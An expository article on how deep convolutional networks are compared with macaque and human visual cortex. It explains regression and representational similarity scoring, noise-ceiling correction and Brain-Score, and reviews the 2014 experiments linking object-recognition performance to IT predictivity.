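# Deep networks and the primate visual cortex: do objective, data and scale produce brain-like representations?

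## What is being compared, and how is a match scored?

The visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. A deep network is a computer program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units that learns from examples. Both can tell a chair from a face in a photograph. Since 2014, neuroscientists have shown the same photographs to monkeys, people and deep networks and compared the resulting activity. Researchers can use the activity in networks that are good at recognising objects to predict, with moderate accuracy, how neurons in the cortex respond, even though almost nothing in those networks was fitted to neural data.

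Neuroscientists want to use such networks as working models of vision. The result has also become the main evidence for the broader idea that a system's representations depend on its task, training data and size, and hardly at all on whether it is a brain or a machine. A representation here is the pattern of activity that an image evokes in a brain area or in a layer of a network. Whether the evidence supports this idea depends heavily on how researchers score a match, because similarity in this field is always a number produced by one particular procedure.

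### From the eye to inferior temporal cortex

Signals from the retina reach the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head. Object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas that starts at V1 and runs forward along the underside of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Neurons in these areas communicate by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Experimenters usually summarise a neuron's response to an image as a firing rate, the number of spikes in a short time window. In V1 the rate depends on a small patch of the visual field, and a typical neuron fires most when that patch contains an edge of a particular orientation. Responses in later areas are harder to describe simply. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, list texture models for V2, curvature models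 for V4 and face models for IT, and judge all of them incomplete. IT receives dense input from V4 and V2. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, describe its neurons as narrowly tuned to complex combinations of features, which might include a certain outline together with a certain texture.

Tolerance to changes in the image also increases along the chain. Turning a chair by 90 degrees and moving it to the left changes nearly every pixel of the photograph, and the V1 response changes too, although the photograph still shows a chair. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reports that population activity in IT can directly support recognition of the category despite such changes, and that V4 is intermediate between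 V1 and IT.

Most of the detailed data come from macaques, because researchers can implant electrodes in them. Humans have corresponding areas. Schrimpf and colleagues call the human ventral stream "near identical" to the macaque's, though they allow for slight differences in anatomy. The similarity matters for their benchmark, which combines recordings from monkey neurons with human behaviour.

### What a convolutional network computes

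A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. In the version that Yamins and colleagues used, each layer performs four operations.

A convolutional layer starts by filtering the image. A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer multiplies each weight by the corresponding pixel in a patch of the image and adds up the results. For example, a 3×3 filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives 3 on a patch whose right column is bright (1) and whose other columns are dark (0). It gives 0 on a uniform patch and −3 if only the left column is bright, so it is a crude detector for one kind of vertical edge. The layer has many different filters. It applies each one at every position of the image, which is what "convolutional" means.

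A threshold then sets values below some level (often zero) to zero, so the −3 becomes zero. Pooling combines neighbouring positions, for example by keeping only the largest value, so a small shift of the edge makes little difference. Normalisation divides each value by some measure of the activity around it, which reduces the effect of contrast. The output goes to the next layer, whose filters work on combinations of edges, and so on through the later layers. One filter at one position is a unit, the nearest thing in the network to a neuron.

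*How can a neural network be like the brain?*, an introduction to the field, recounts how Yann LeCun designed an early convolutional network in the late 1980s with Hubel and Wiesel's classic work on the visual cortex in mind. So some brain-like structure was there before any training, which complicates every later claim about what training does.

Training requires an objective, a quantity for the network to improve. For naming objects, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives "chair" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of a chair, the penalty is 1.61; at 0.9 it is 0.11. After each batch of photographs, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Many passes through about a million labelled photographs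 produce filters that nobody wrote by hand. An objective can also guide a cruder process. In one of their 2014 experiments, Yamins and colleagues drew filter weights at random and searched over 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds, for the networks that categorised best.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that training a network on a task helps it predict neurons' responses. If so, a network trained to recognise objects should predict them better than an untrained copy of the same network.

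The strong claim is that objective, data and scale are enough to determine the representation, whatever the system is made of. With enough training, differences between network designs, and ultimately between silicon and cells, would stop affecting the representation. Establishing this requires much more than a gap between two scores. Networks with different designs must arrive at the same representation, it must be the brain's, and the score must measure the whole representation rather than a convenient part.

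Yamins and colleagues wrote that categorisation performance and the hierarchical architecture "work in concert", and that neither is sufficient on its own.

### What the instruments record

An electrode is a fine contact inserted into the cortex. It picks up spikes from one or a few neurons near its tip, so researchers refer to a neural site rather than a neuron. Electrodes record the timing of spikes to the millisecond, but they sample only a tiny fraction of the cells in an area.

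Functional MRI (fMRI) can scan the whole human brain without surgery. It detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by seconds. Its smallest unit, the voxel, pools hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure electric and magnetic fields at the head. They are as fast as implanted electrodes, but each sensor mixes signals from a large part of the brain, so they are much better at showing when something happens than where.

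Much of the early work used a dataset from Najib Majaj, Ha Hong and colleagues (2015). *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. The 2,560 images are greyscale pictures of 64 objects in eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables). The experimenters made each image by pasting a 3D model of an object onto a natural background at a random position, size and angle. Two macaques had three electrode arrays each, one in V4 and two in IT, which together gave 88 usable sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys saw each image about 50 times, in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds at a time with a 100-millisecond gap before the next image. Each site's response is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

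That is a small and rather artificial set of images by current standards. In *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax of the ventral stream*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from V1, V4 and IT while macaques viewed photographs from THINGS, a large collection of object pictures. The dataset is called TVSD, and its public release, NIN's *TVSD* (2024), covers two animals. For humans, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) provides fMRI responses to tens of thousands of photographs.

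Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, evaluated networks on eight public datasets, with these image counts:

| Dataset | Recording | Species | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Ziemba | electrodes in V1, V2 | macaque | 135 |
| Majaj and Hong | electrodes in V4, IT | macaque | 3,200 |
| TVSD | electrodes in V1, V4, IT | macaque | 22,248 |
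| Natural Scenes Dataset | fMRI | human | 70,000 |
| THINGS-fMRI | fMRI | human | 8,640 |
| THINGS-MEG | MEG | human | 22,248 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | EEG | human | 22,248 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | EEG | human | 16,740 |

The count for Majaj and Hong is larger than the 2,560 images in the 2018 version of Brain-Score.

### Predicting neurons by regression

The units in a network don't come already matched to neurons, so researchers usually use regression to find, for each neural site, a weighted sum of units that responds like it. Yamins and colleagues call this weighted sum a "synthetic neuron".

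Suppose the recordings exist. The researcher runs the same images through the network, picks a layer and writes down the activity of every unit in it. For an image $x$ this gives a long list of numbers $z(x)$. The recorded response of one site is a single number $y(x)$. The prediction is

$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

with one weight in $w$ for every unit, plus a constant $b$. The researcher sets aside some of the images and finds the weights on the rest, commonly by ridge regression, which minimises

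$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{training images}} \big(y(x) - w \cdot z(x) - b\big)^2 \;+\; \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is the ordinary squared error. The other term penalises large weights, which is needed because a layer may have tens of thousands of units while the dataset has a few thousand images. With more weights than images, a vast number of settings fit the training images perfectly, but most of them predict poorly on new images. For example, if two units have identical activity on every training image, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) all give the same predictions there. On a new image where the units differ a little, the last pair magnifies the difference about a hundredfold, so its prediction can be far off. Its penalty is 19,801 times α, against 0.5 times α for the middle pair, so ridge regression avoids it. Researchers choose α by cross-validation, which means trying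 several values and keeping the one that predicts best on training images left out of the fit.

Then comes the test. The weights stay fixed, the formula predicts the site's response to the images set aside, and the raw score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded responses:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

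A value of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the responses, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Schrimpf and colleagues take the median over all sites in an area, repeat the procedure with different divisions of the images, and average the results. Other papers square $r$ to get the share of variance explained. This family of scores is called neural predictivity.

The 2018 Brain-Score compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions and used partial least squares, a relative of ridge regression, with 25 components. Gokce and colleagues use ridge regression, after a random projection to 30,000 dimensions in their large-scale comparisons. Both mappings are linear because the pixels already contain all the visual information the monkey received, so a powerful enough mapping could in principle compute IT responses directly from them, without any contribution from the network. A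 linear mapping can only reweight what is already in the layer. It still has a lot of freedom, because it fits separate weights for every site, so a network quite unlike the brain might score well.

### Which layer goes with which area?

A network may have dozens of layers, and none is labeled as the match for a brain area such as V4, so researchers choose one by testing them. Gokce and colleagues divide the training images into five parts, fit the regression on four, and predict responses to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They do this for every candidate layer, average the noise-corrected scores over the animals or people in the dataset, and choose the layer with the highest average. They use the test images only after making this choice.

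The order matters because if the layer were chosen using the test images, the best of thirty scores would be too high partly by luck. The procedure also treats each area separately, so the layer for V4 need not come before the layer for IT. When the layers do come out in anatomical order, that is a small piece of evidence in addition to the scores.

Brain-Score similarly requires anyone who submits a network to state which layer stands for which brain area and how many degrees of the visual field the input image covers. Schrimpf and colleagues argue that a model without these commitments makes no prediction that an experiment could refute.

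### Correcting for noise

A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex responds differently each time the monkey sees the same image. Even a perfect model of the neuron could not predict this variation, so its score would fall short of 1. The best score any model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives it from first principles. Split the recorded response into a part that depends only on the image (the average over infinitely many repeats) and a remainder that varies from repeat to repeat. The best possible model outputs the first part exactly. Its correlation with the recorded responses is then

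$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the repeatable part}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability. Nobody can observe the repeatable part directly, so researchers estimate the reliability from the repeats. They divide the repeats of every image at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. This split-half correlation is too pessimistic for the full dataset, because each half has only half the repeats and is therefore noisier. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910, for mental tests, makes up the difference:

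$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \, r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

At one example site, the network's predictions correlate with the recorded responses at 0.60, and the split-half correlation is 0.50. Squaring 0.60 gives 0.36, the share of the site's total variance that the network explains. The reliability is 2 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.667, meaning that two thirds of the variance is explainable and the other third is noise. The noise-corrected explained variance is 0.36 / 0.667 = 0.54, so the network captures slightly more than half of the explainable variance.

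Staying with correlations is equally correct. The ceiling is then the square root of 0.667, which is 0.816, and the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.816 = 0.73, which gives 0.54 again when squared.

Dividing the correlation of 0.60 by the reliability of 0.667 gives 0.90, which makes the network look nearly perfect. This is a mistake, because a split-half reliability is a limit on explained variance, even though it looks like a correlation. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn about this in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*. They reviewed the literature systematically and found that the mistaken reading was the most common one. A published claim that a network is "close to the noise ceiling" therefore needs checking before anyone builds on it.

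The correction makes datasets comparable. Showing every image twice as often would raise the reliability of the example site from 0.667 to 0.80, and a network with the same underlying match would get a raw correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.60. The corrected value would stay at 0.54 because only the recording has improved.

### How accurate are the ceilings?

All of this assumes that the noise ceiling is estimated correctly. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, examined the five methods in common use. They derived formulas for what four of them converge to, and tested all five on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and on real fMRI and EEG data. They found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling, each under different conditions. An estimate that is too low inflates the network's corrected score.

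If the brain's repeatable response is the same on every repeat, the split-half method works well, provided that the number of repeats is even and all repeats are equally noisy. So does the alternative that Maier and colleagues prefer, which estimates the noise directly from the variance across repeats. But the response may change between sessions or as an image becomes familiar, and it certainly differs between people. Both methods then count some of the genuine response as noise.

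This error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of repeats. If the response varied between repeats by as much as the stable signal, a dataset with 12 repeats would underestimate the reliability by about 9 per cent, and one with 50 repeats by about 2 per cent. By this calculation, the error should be fairly small for the Majaj and Hong recordings. However, the study did not test electrode data, so this is an extrapolation from its formulas.

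The average estimate can also be too high. When a site has a weak signal and was recorded with few images, chance can push its estimate below zero. The formulas set these negative estimates to zero but keep the ones that chance pushed up.

The ceiling is harder to estimate in experiments where each person sees a film or hears a story only once, because the only repeats come from different people. Some methods correlate one person's response with the average of the others, but their estimates stay below the true ceiling no matter how many people take part. Another method predicts one person's recording from everyone else's and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. Its estimates were also too low in simulation, which may explain why published models often score above their estimated ceiling.

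Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the uncorrected score to the corrected one when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. For the example site, the interval for explained variance would be 0.36 to 0.54.

### Comparing distances between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without fitting a mapping between them. The researcher measures how much the brain's responses differ between each pair of stimuli, does the same for the network, and then compares the two sets of measurements.

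*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the central object, the representational dissimilarity matrix, as a square table with one row and one column per image. Each entry gives the dissimilarity between the activity patterns that two images evoke, for instance 1 minus their correlation, so the diagonal is zero. The table can be computed from neurons, voxels or network units, and its size depends only on the number of images. *Representational geometry* points out that tables can therefore be compared without establishing which unit corresponds to which neuron.

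Take three images: a car, a boat and a plane. They form three pairs. In the network, car and boat are closest (rank 1), car and plane come next (rank 2), and boat and plane are furthest apart (rank 3). In the brain the first two pairs swap places:

| Pair | Rank in network | Rank in brain | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| car–boat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–plane | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| boat–plane | 3 | 3 | 0 |

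The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals $1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs. Here that is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. With only three pairs, this score is not meaningful, because half of all possible orderings would score 0.5 or better. Real studies use many more images. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared a network with fMRI and MEG recordings from 15 people, using 118 photographs, which form 6,903 pairs.

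RSA and regression can disagree. Suppose a layer contains exactly the features that drive IT, but they make up a tiny share of its activity, and the rest of the layer responds to something else. Regression can give the relevant units large weights, so the layer can still score high. Plain RSA doesn't reweight the units, so the unrelated ones dominate the distances and the score is low. *How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the difference in terms of shapes. Under regression, two representations match if stretching and squashing turns one into the other, whereas RSA comes closer to requiring that the distances already agree.

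For the strong claim, RSA looks like the more relevant test, since a system with the same representation would not need reweighting. But RSA isn't clearly the natural measure either, because its result depends on the images, the choice of distance and the noise in the recordings. Human imaging studies have tended to use RSA and electrode studies regression, more for historical reasons than principled ones. Of the two founding papers of 2014, the one by Yamins and colleagues relied mainly on regression, while *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared the dissimilarity matrices of 37 models with those of human and monkey IT.

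### What goes into a Brain-Score

By 2018 there were dozens of networks to compare, but every laboratory had its own data and scoring method. In response, Schrimpf and colleagues created Brain-Score, a public platform that runs any submitted network through the same tests. They use "benchmark" to mean a dataset together with a procedure for running the experiment on a network and a formula for turning the result into a number.

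The original Brain-Score was the unweighted average of neural predictivity for V4, neural predictivity for IT, and a behavioural score. For the behavioural part, 1,472 people on a crowdsourcing website saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects it had contained. The benchmark used 240 images and 24 objects. The behavioural score measures how closely the network's pattern of errors matches people's across images and wrong alternatives. Because people make mistakes, a network that made none would not get a perfect score.

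Averaging scores with equal weights does not give them equal influence on the ranking. Schrimpf and colleagues defended equal weights in 2020 because any other choice seemed arbitrary, but scores that vary more between networks have more effect on the ranking. If networks range from 0.2 to 0.6 on behaviour but only from 0.45 to 0.50 on IT, the ranking by average will follow behaviour almost entirely. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found a similar pattern on the real platform, where behaviour explained 95 per cent of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity only 33 per cent. (The two overlap, so they need not add up to 100.) A network's place on the leaderboard therefore mostly reflects its behaviour, and assessing its representations requires looking at the scores for the separate areas.

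The platform has since grown to include dozens of datasets and an extension to language models, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. Some benchmarks are private, so modellers can get a score without seeing the data, which makes it harder to tune a network to the test.

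## What did the 2014 experiments find?

Before 2014, neuroscientists could predict the responses of individual V1 neurons fairly well with a simple edge-detecting filter, but they had no comparable model for V4 and IT. According to Yamins and colleagues, models built from theoretical principles missed important features of the representation in both monkeys and humans. Attempts to fit the responses of V4 and IT neurons directly had only limited success.

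The best-known hand-designed model was HMAX, which extends Hubel and Wiesel's account of V1 to the rest of the ventral stream. It alternates between S layers and C layers. S layers respond most when a patch of the image closely matches a stored template. C layers pool these responses by keeping the largest across neighbouring positions and sizes. The designers took many of the model's settings from the physiological literature, but it recognised objects poorly when they varied a lot in position, size and angle.

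Yamins and colleagues started from the function of IT instead of its anatomy. Since IT supports object recognition, a perfect model of IT would have to recognise objects well. But a system that recognises objects well isn't necessarily a good model of IT, because it might work quite differently. The experiment tested whether hierarchical convolutional networks that recognise objects well are also good models of IT.

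### The recordings and the task

The researchers recorded from 168 neural sites in IT and 128 in V4, in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of 64 objects, from the same eight categories as in the Majaj and Hong dataset. The backgrounds were unrelated to the objects, so sky was no more likely to appear behind a plane than behind a table.

The images had three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, every object kept a fixed position, size and orientation. At the highest, an object could rotate by up to 180 degrees around any axis, change size by a factor of 2.5 and appear anywhere in the frame.

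IT handles this variation better than earlier visual areas do. Yamins and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the category from the recorded activity, and compared them with people doing the same task online. Classifiers trained on IT activity did about as well as people at all three levels of variation, while those trained on V4 activity did so only on the easy images. HMAX did worse than V4 on the hard images, even though the researchers had trained it on the test images to give it the best chance.

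### Searching through thousands of networks

The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks. Each network had 57 settings, including the number of layers (one to three), the size of the region each unit received input from and the type of pooling. For every network, they measured how well a linear classifier could identify the categories from its outputs, and how well a regression on those outputs predicted responses at the IT sites.

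They chose the networks in three separate ways:

| How the networks were chosen | Number of networks | Correlation between categorisation and IT predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,016 | 0.55 |
| For categorisation performance | 2,043 | 0.78 |
| For fit to the IT recordings | 1,876 | 0.80 |

Networks that categorised better also tended to predict IT better, however the researchers had chosen them. The squared correlations imply that performance accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in IT predictivity among the random networks and 61 per cent among those selected for performance. Yamins and colleagues read the increase as a sign that selection finds kinds of network in which performance and IT predictivity are more tightly linked. That is uncertain, because a correlation also rises when the networks cover a wider range of performance.

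More convincingly, the best networks selected for categorisation predicted IT as well as the best ones selected directly for predicting IT, whereas selecting for IT fit did not produce equally good categorisers. No single parameter, such as the size of the receptive fields in the top layer, correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as categorisation performance did.

All of these networks used random filter weights. The ranges for those weights were among the 57 settings, so selection could change the architecture and the overall statistics of the filters, but it did not train individual weights. Most of what the search optimised would usually count as architecture, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that training on object recognition makes a network brain-like.

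### Building a stronger network

The searched networks were weak, with a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.75 at best, where guessing gives 0.5. To find out whether the trend continued, the researchers needed a network that could match people on the hard images.

They built it with a procedure called hierarchical modular optimisation, and the network is known as HMO. Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*, a conference paper from 2013, give the details. They made a separate screening set of 4,500 synthetic images, with 125 images of each of 36 everyday objects. The procedure then went as follows:

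1. A search program looks for individual networks that do well at telling the 36 objects apart.
2. A boosting algorithm picks ten networks that make different mistakes, and the program joins their outputs.
3. The search starts again, but now counts only the images that the combined network gets wrong.
4. After three rounds, the joined outputs can serve as the input to another layer built in the same way.

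The result was a four-layer network that turns any image into 1,250 numbers. It combines specialised components, which the researchers compare to the specialised subregions of the ventral stream.

According to the 2013 paper, all the models, including HMO, used randomly chosen filters, and only the filters' mean and variance could be adjusted. The labels in the screening set could therefore influence HMO through the choice of settings, the choice of networks to combine and, at most, a lucky random draw. When the researchers later examined which parameters mattered most in HMO, they found that these included the mean and spread of the filters and the setting that determines whether pooling takes the maximum or the average.

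The test images shared no objects, categories or backgrounds with the screening set, and the researchers made them with different rendering software. HMO still matched the performance of the IT sites and came within one standard deviation of average human performance even at the highest level of variation.

### How well did it predict IT?

HMO's top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the median IT site. Each layer did better than the one before it. Across HMO, its intermediate versions and the older models, categorisation performance correlated with IT predictivity at 0.87, so the trend held well beyond the weak networks of the first search. (It weakened among the far more accurate networks of later years.)

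The older models did about half as well. Yamins and colleagues describe HMO as a nearly 100 per cent improvement over the best of them. Their conference abstract, *Predicting IT and V4 Neural Responses With Performance-Optimized Neural Networks*, reports a 90 per cent improvement, which would mean the best older model explained about 25 per cent of the variance. HMAX was not significantly better than a model of V2, although it was designed to model the higher areas.

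Explaining 48.5 per cent of the repeatable response was impressive in 2014 for a network with only its final linear weights fitted to neural data, and comparable to what V1 models achieved on complex images. But just over half of it remained unexplained.

### Why knowing the categories is not enough

There is a simple alternative explanation for these results. Some IT neurons respond mainly to faces or to chairs, so perhaps any model that can tell faces from chairs would predict their responses.

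To test this, Yamins and colleagues built a "category ideal observer", a hypothetical model that has only the correct category label for each image. It therefore categorises perfectly, so if categorisation were all that mattered, it should have predicted IT at least as well as HMO.

A model given only the category labels predicted IT better than chance, but significantly worse than HMO. IT responses vary a lot within categories, and HMO captured some of that variation. Suppose a site fires at 40 spikes per second for an upright chair, 20 for a tilted chair and 5 for any boat. A model with only the labels has to predict the same value for both chairs, say 30, so it is wrong about each. In V4, where responses depend little on category, the label-based models explained essentially nothing.

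The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the regression can use only a handful of category labels in one case and HMO's 1,250 outputs in the other. It shows that category labels alone don't account for the match, but not that HMO's features are the only ones that could produce it. The older models partly address that concern, because they also offer rich sets of image features but predicted IT much less well.

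### Networks with learned filters

By 2014, computer vision had networks that learned their filters by gradient descent on very large collections of labelled photographs. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, tested two of them alongside HMO. One was AlexNet, the 2012 network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its training included about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The other was an eight-layer network by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Neither was designed or trained using the neural recordings.

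The study came from the same laboratory and used the same numbers of sites in IT and V4. Its 1,960 images showed 49 objects from seven categories, all with large variations in position, size and angle. The monkeys saw each image 47 times.

The experiments mainly tested whether a network's features are as useful for recognition as IT's. A direct comparison would favor the network, because it provides thousands of noiseless features while the electrodes provide noisy recordings from far fewer sites. Cadieu and colleagues used only 80 features from each network, compared them with 80 recorded sites, and added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings. A classifier needs only a simple boundary to separate categories in a good representation, so they measured how accurately it could recover the category as they allowed increasingly complicated boundaries.

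Under these conditions, the Zeiler and Fergus network matched IT at every level of complexity. AlexNet and HMO performed worse than IT but better than V4, and HMAX was close to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 40 isolated single neurons, which are noisier, both networks with learned filters outperformed IT.

Two representations can be equally useful for recognition and still differ, so Cadieu and colleagues also ran the usual regression. Both networks with learned filters predicted the IT sites better than HMO did. For comparison, the researchers also predicted the IT sites from the recorded sites in V4, which provides the main input to IT. The networks did about as well as this sample of V4.

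The networks and V4 seem to have predicted IT responses well for different reasons. Across IT sites, the accuracy of predictions from V4 correlated only moderately (0.48) with the accuracy of those from the Zeiler and Fergus network. The same correlation between the two networks with learned filters was 0.96, so they did well and badly on almost the same sites. This would be expected if similar training produces similar features, but it also means that the second network adds little independent evidence about the brain. No model explained all of the explainable variance.

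### Does the match survive without fitting?

The predictions so far all depend on a fitted regression, which representational similarity analysis (RSA) can do without.

Yamins and colleagues reported such an analysis and found that the pattern of distances predicted by HMO was close to the noise ceiling for IT. The match held for objects and even categories left out of the fit. However, they calculated the distances after the regression, from the predicted responses of IT sites rather than from HMO's raw outputs. Cadieu and colleagues found that AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network reached the noise limit after a fit to IT, but that both networks and HMO fell clearly short without one. The networks seem to contain most of the features needed to reproduce IT's pattern of distances, but in different proportions from IT.

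Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte applied RSA to fMRI from four people and to cell recordings from two monkeys. Most of their 37 models were hand-designed features from computer vision or biologically inspired hierarchies such as HMAX. Eight were the layers of AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The 96 test images showed isolated objects on a grey background. Half were animate (faces and bodies of people and animals) and half were inanimate.

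Their measure was Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, a rank correlation. It takes two pairs of images at a time and checks whether the brain and the model agree about which pair is further apart. The score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so a score of 0.24 means about 62 per cent agreement and 38 per cent disagreement if there are no ties. Some of the results were:

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT | Human early visual cortex |
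|---|---|---|---|
| HMAX, all stages together | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| AlexNet layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, remixed and reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

For human IT, the noise ceiling was between 0.26 and 0.48, so layer 7 came close but did not reach it. Layer 7 was significantly better than the 27 older models combined for human IT, but not for monkey IT. Layer 8, which holds the scores for the 1,000 categories AlexNet was trained to recognize, did much worse than layer 7. This fits the result for the category ideal observer, since the representation closer to the labels was less like IT.

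The older models failed mainly on categories. Human and monkey IT both group human faces with animal faces, although the two look very different, and separate animate from inanimate objects. The older models grouped the human faces, which were nearly all frontal and looked alike, but did not reproduce the wider groupings. Category divisions explained about 40 per cent of the variance in distances between responses in human IT, and less than 16 per cent in each of these models.

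The model in the last row of the table had extra training and fitting. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used 884 other images to train three classifiers on layer 7, which distinguished animate from inanimate objects, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. They then fitted one weight for each classifier and each layer to the human data, testing on images left out of the fit. The combination reached the noise ceiling. The same procedure applied to the older models gave only 0.13, slightly worse than combining them with equal weights. So the extra fitting alone could not produce the match, and the older models lacked something that AlexNet had.

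It is less clear what that something was. The paper's title attributes it to supervised training, which is training with labels. But AlexNet was also deeper than most of its rivals and had seen over a thousand times more images. The two older models that used labels learned from only the 884 images. The comparison did not include a deep network trained on a million photographs without labels, so it could not separate the effect of labels from the effects of depth and data.

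Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also cautioned that their best model "fully explains" the IT data only in the sense that any remaining difference was too small to detect with 96 images and four people. They noted the biological problem that no animal grows up with a million labelled photographs. They suggested that context might take the place of labels, since different views of an object tend to follow one another in time and similar things often move or sound alike.

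### Do the layers line up with the areas?

If a network is a good model of the whole ventral stream, its layers should match the stream's areas in order, from early to late. This is a harder test than predicting IT alone, because the training objective acts only on the network's final output.

Different layers of HMO best matched V4 and IT. Its third layer explained 51.7 per cent of the variance in V4, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best older model, a model of V2. The top layer, which best matched IT, explained only about 34 per cent of V4, according to the conference abstract by Yamins and colleagues. In the human data of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, AlexNet's second and third layers matched early visual cortex best, and its sixth and seventh matched IT best. HMAX's early stages matched early visual cortex even better than AlexNet did, with a score of 0.22. Hand-designed models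 were therefore competitive at the start of the ventral stream, where neuroscientists already knew which features to build in.

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) produced the most detailed map in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, which was published in a journal the following year. They used existing fMRI recordings of one person looking at greyscale photographs, 1,750 for fitting and 120 for testing. Their network had learned to name objects in 1.2 million photographs and had five convolutional layers and three further layers. For each of 25,915 voxels, they fitted a separate ridge regression from every layer and assigned the voxel to the layer that best predicted its responses to held-out training images.

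They then averaged the layer numbers within each area. The lateral occipital complex (LOC) is a human object-selective region that they place in posterior IT.

| Area | Mean best layer | Correlation with test responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The order of the layers matched the anatomical order of the visual areas, although the procedure did not require this. From earlier to later areas, the preferred features changed from edges and textures to object parts and whole objects.

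These are averages over voxels that vary considerably, and they come from a single person. Güçlü and van Gerven could use only the 13 per cent of voxels that the network predicted better than chance. The correlations are not corrected for noise, so the lower values for V4 and LOC do not necessarily mean that the network models those areas worse. The researchers link the decline partly to weaker signals. Later layers also respond to larger regions of the image, as later brain areas do, so some of the ordering could reflect the size of the region rather than the complexity of what a unit detects.

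Still, the ordering appeared in monkeys and humans, with electrodes and fMRI, and with both regression and distance comparisons, so it is hard to attribute to any one method.

The same voxels also held enough information to identify which photograph the person had seen. Using V1, V2, V4 and LOC together, Güçlü and van Gerven picked the correct photograph out of 1,870 every time. Using only V4 and LOC, they picked the correct one out of 120 candidates 55 per cent of the time, and the photographs they chose by mistake usually had a similar meaning but a different layout.

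### What the researchers concluded

Yamins and colleagues concluded that two constraints had together shaped the visual cortex. The functional constraint is that the system has to recognise objects despite large changes in their appearance. The structural constraint is that it has to do so with a hierarchy of simple operations. As evidence for the functional constraint, they found that among networks built from the same operations, those that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. For the structural constraint, they cited the category ideal observer, which performed perfectly but had no hierarchy and predicted IT poorly.

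The 2014 experiments gave neuroscientists a different way to explain a brain area. They had usually worked upwards, finding out what each neuron in a lower area responds to before moving on to the next area. Yamins and colleagues proposed to describe IT as the result of evolution and development selecting for recognition, and V4 as whatever best supports IT. In 2016 Yamins and DiCarlo set this out as a general method called goal-driven modelling. A researcher chooses a class of architectures and a task that the brain area plausibly serves, optimises a network from that class for the task, and only then compares it with neurons.

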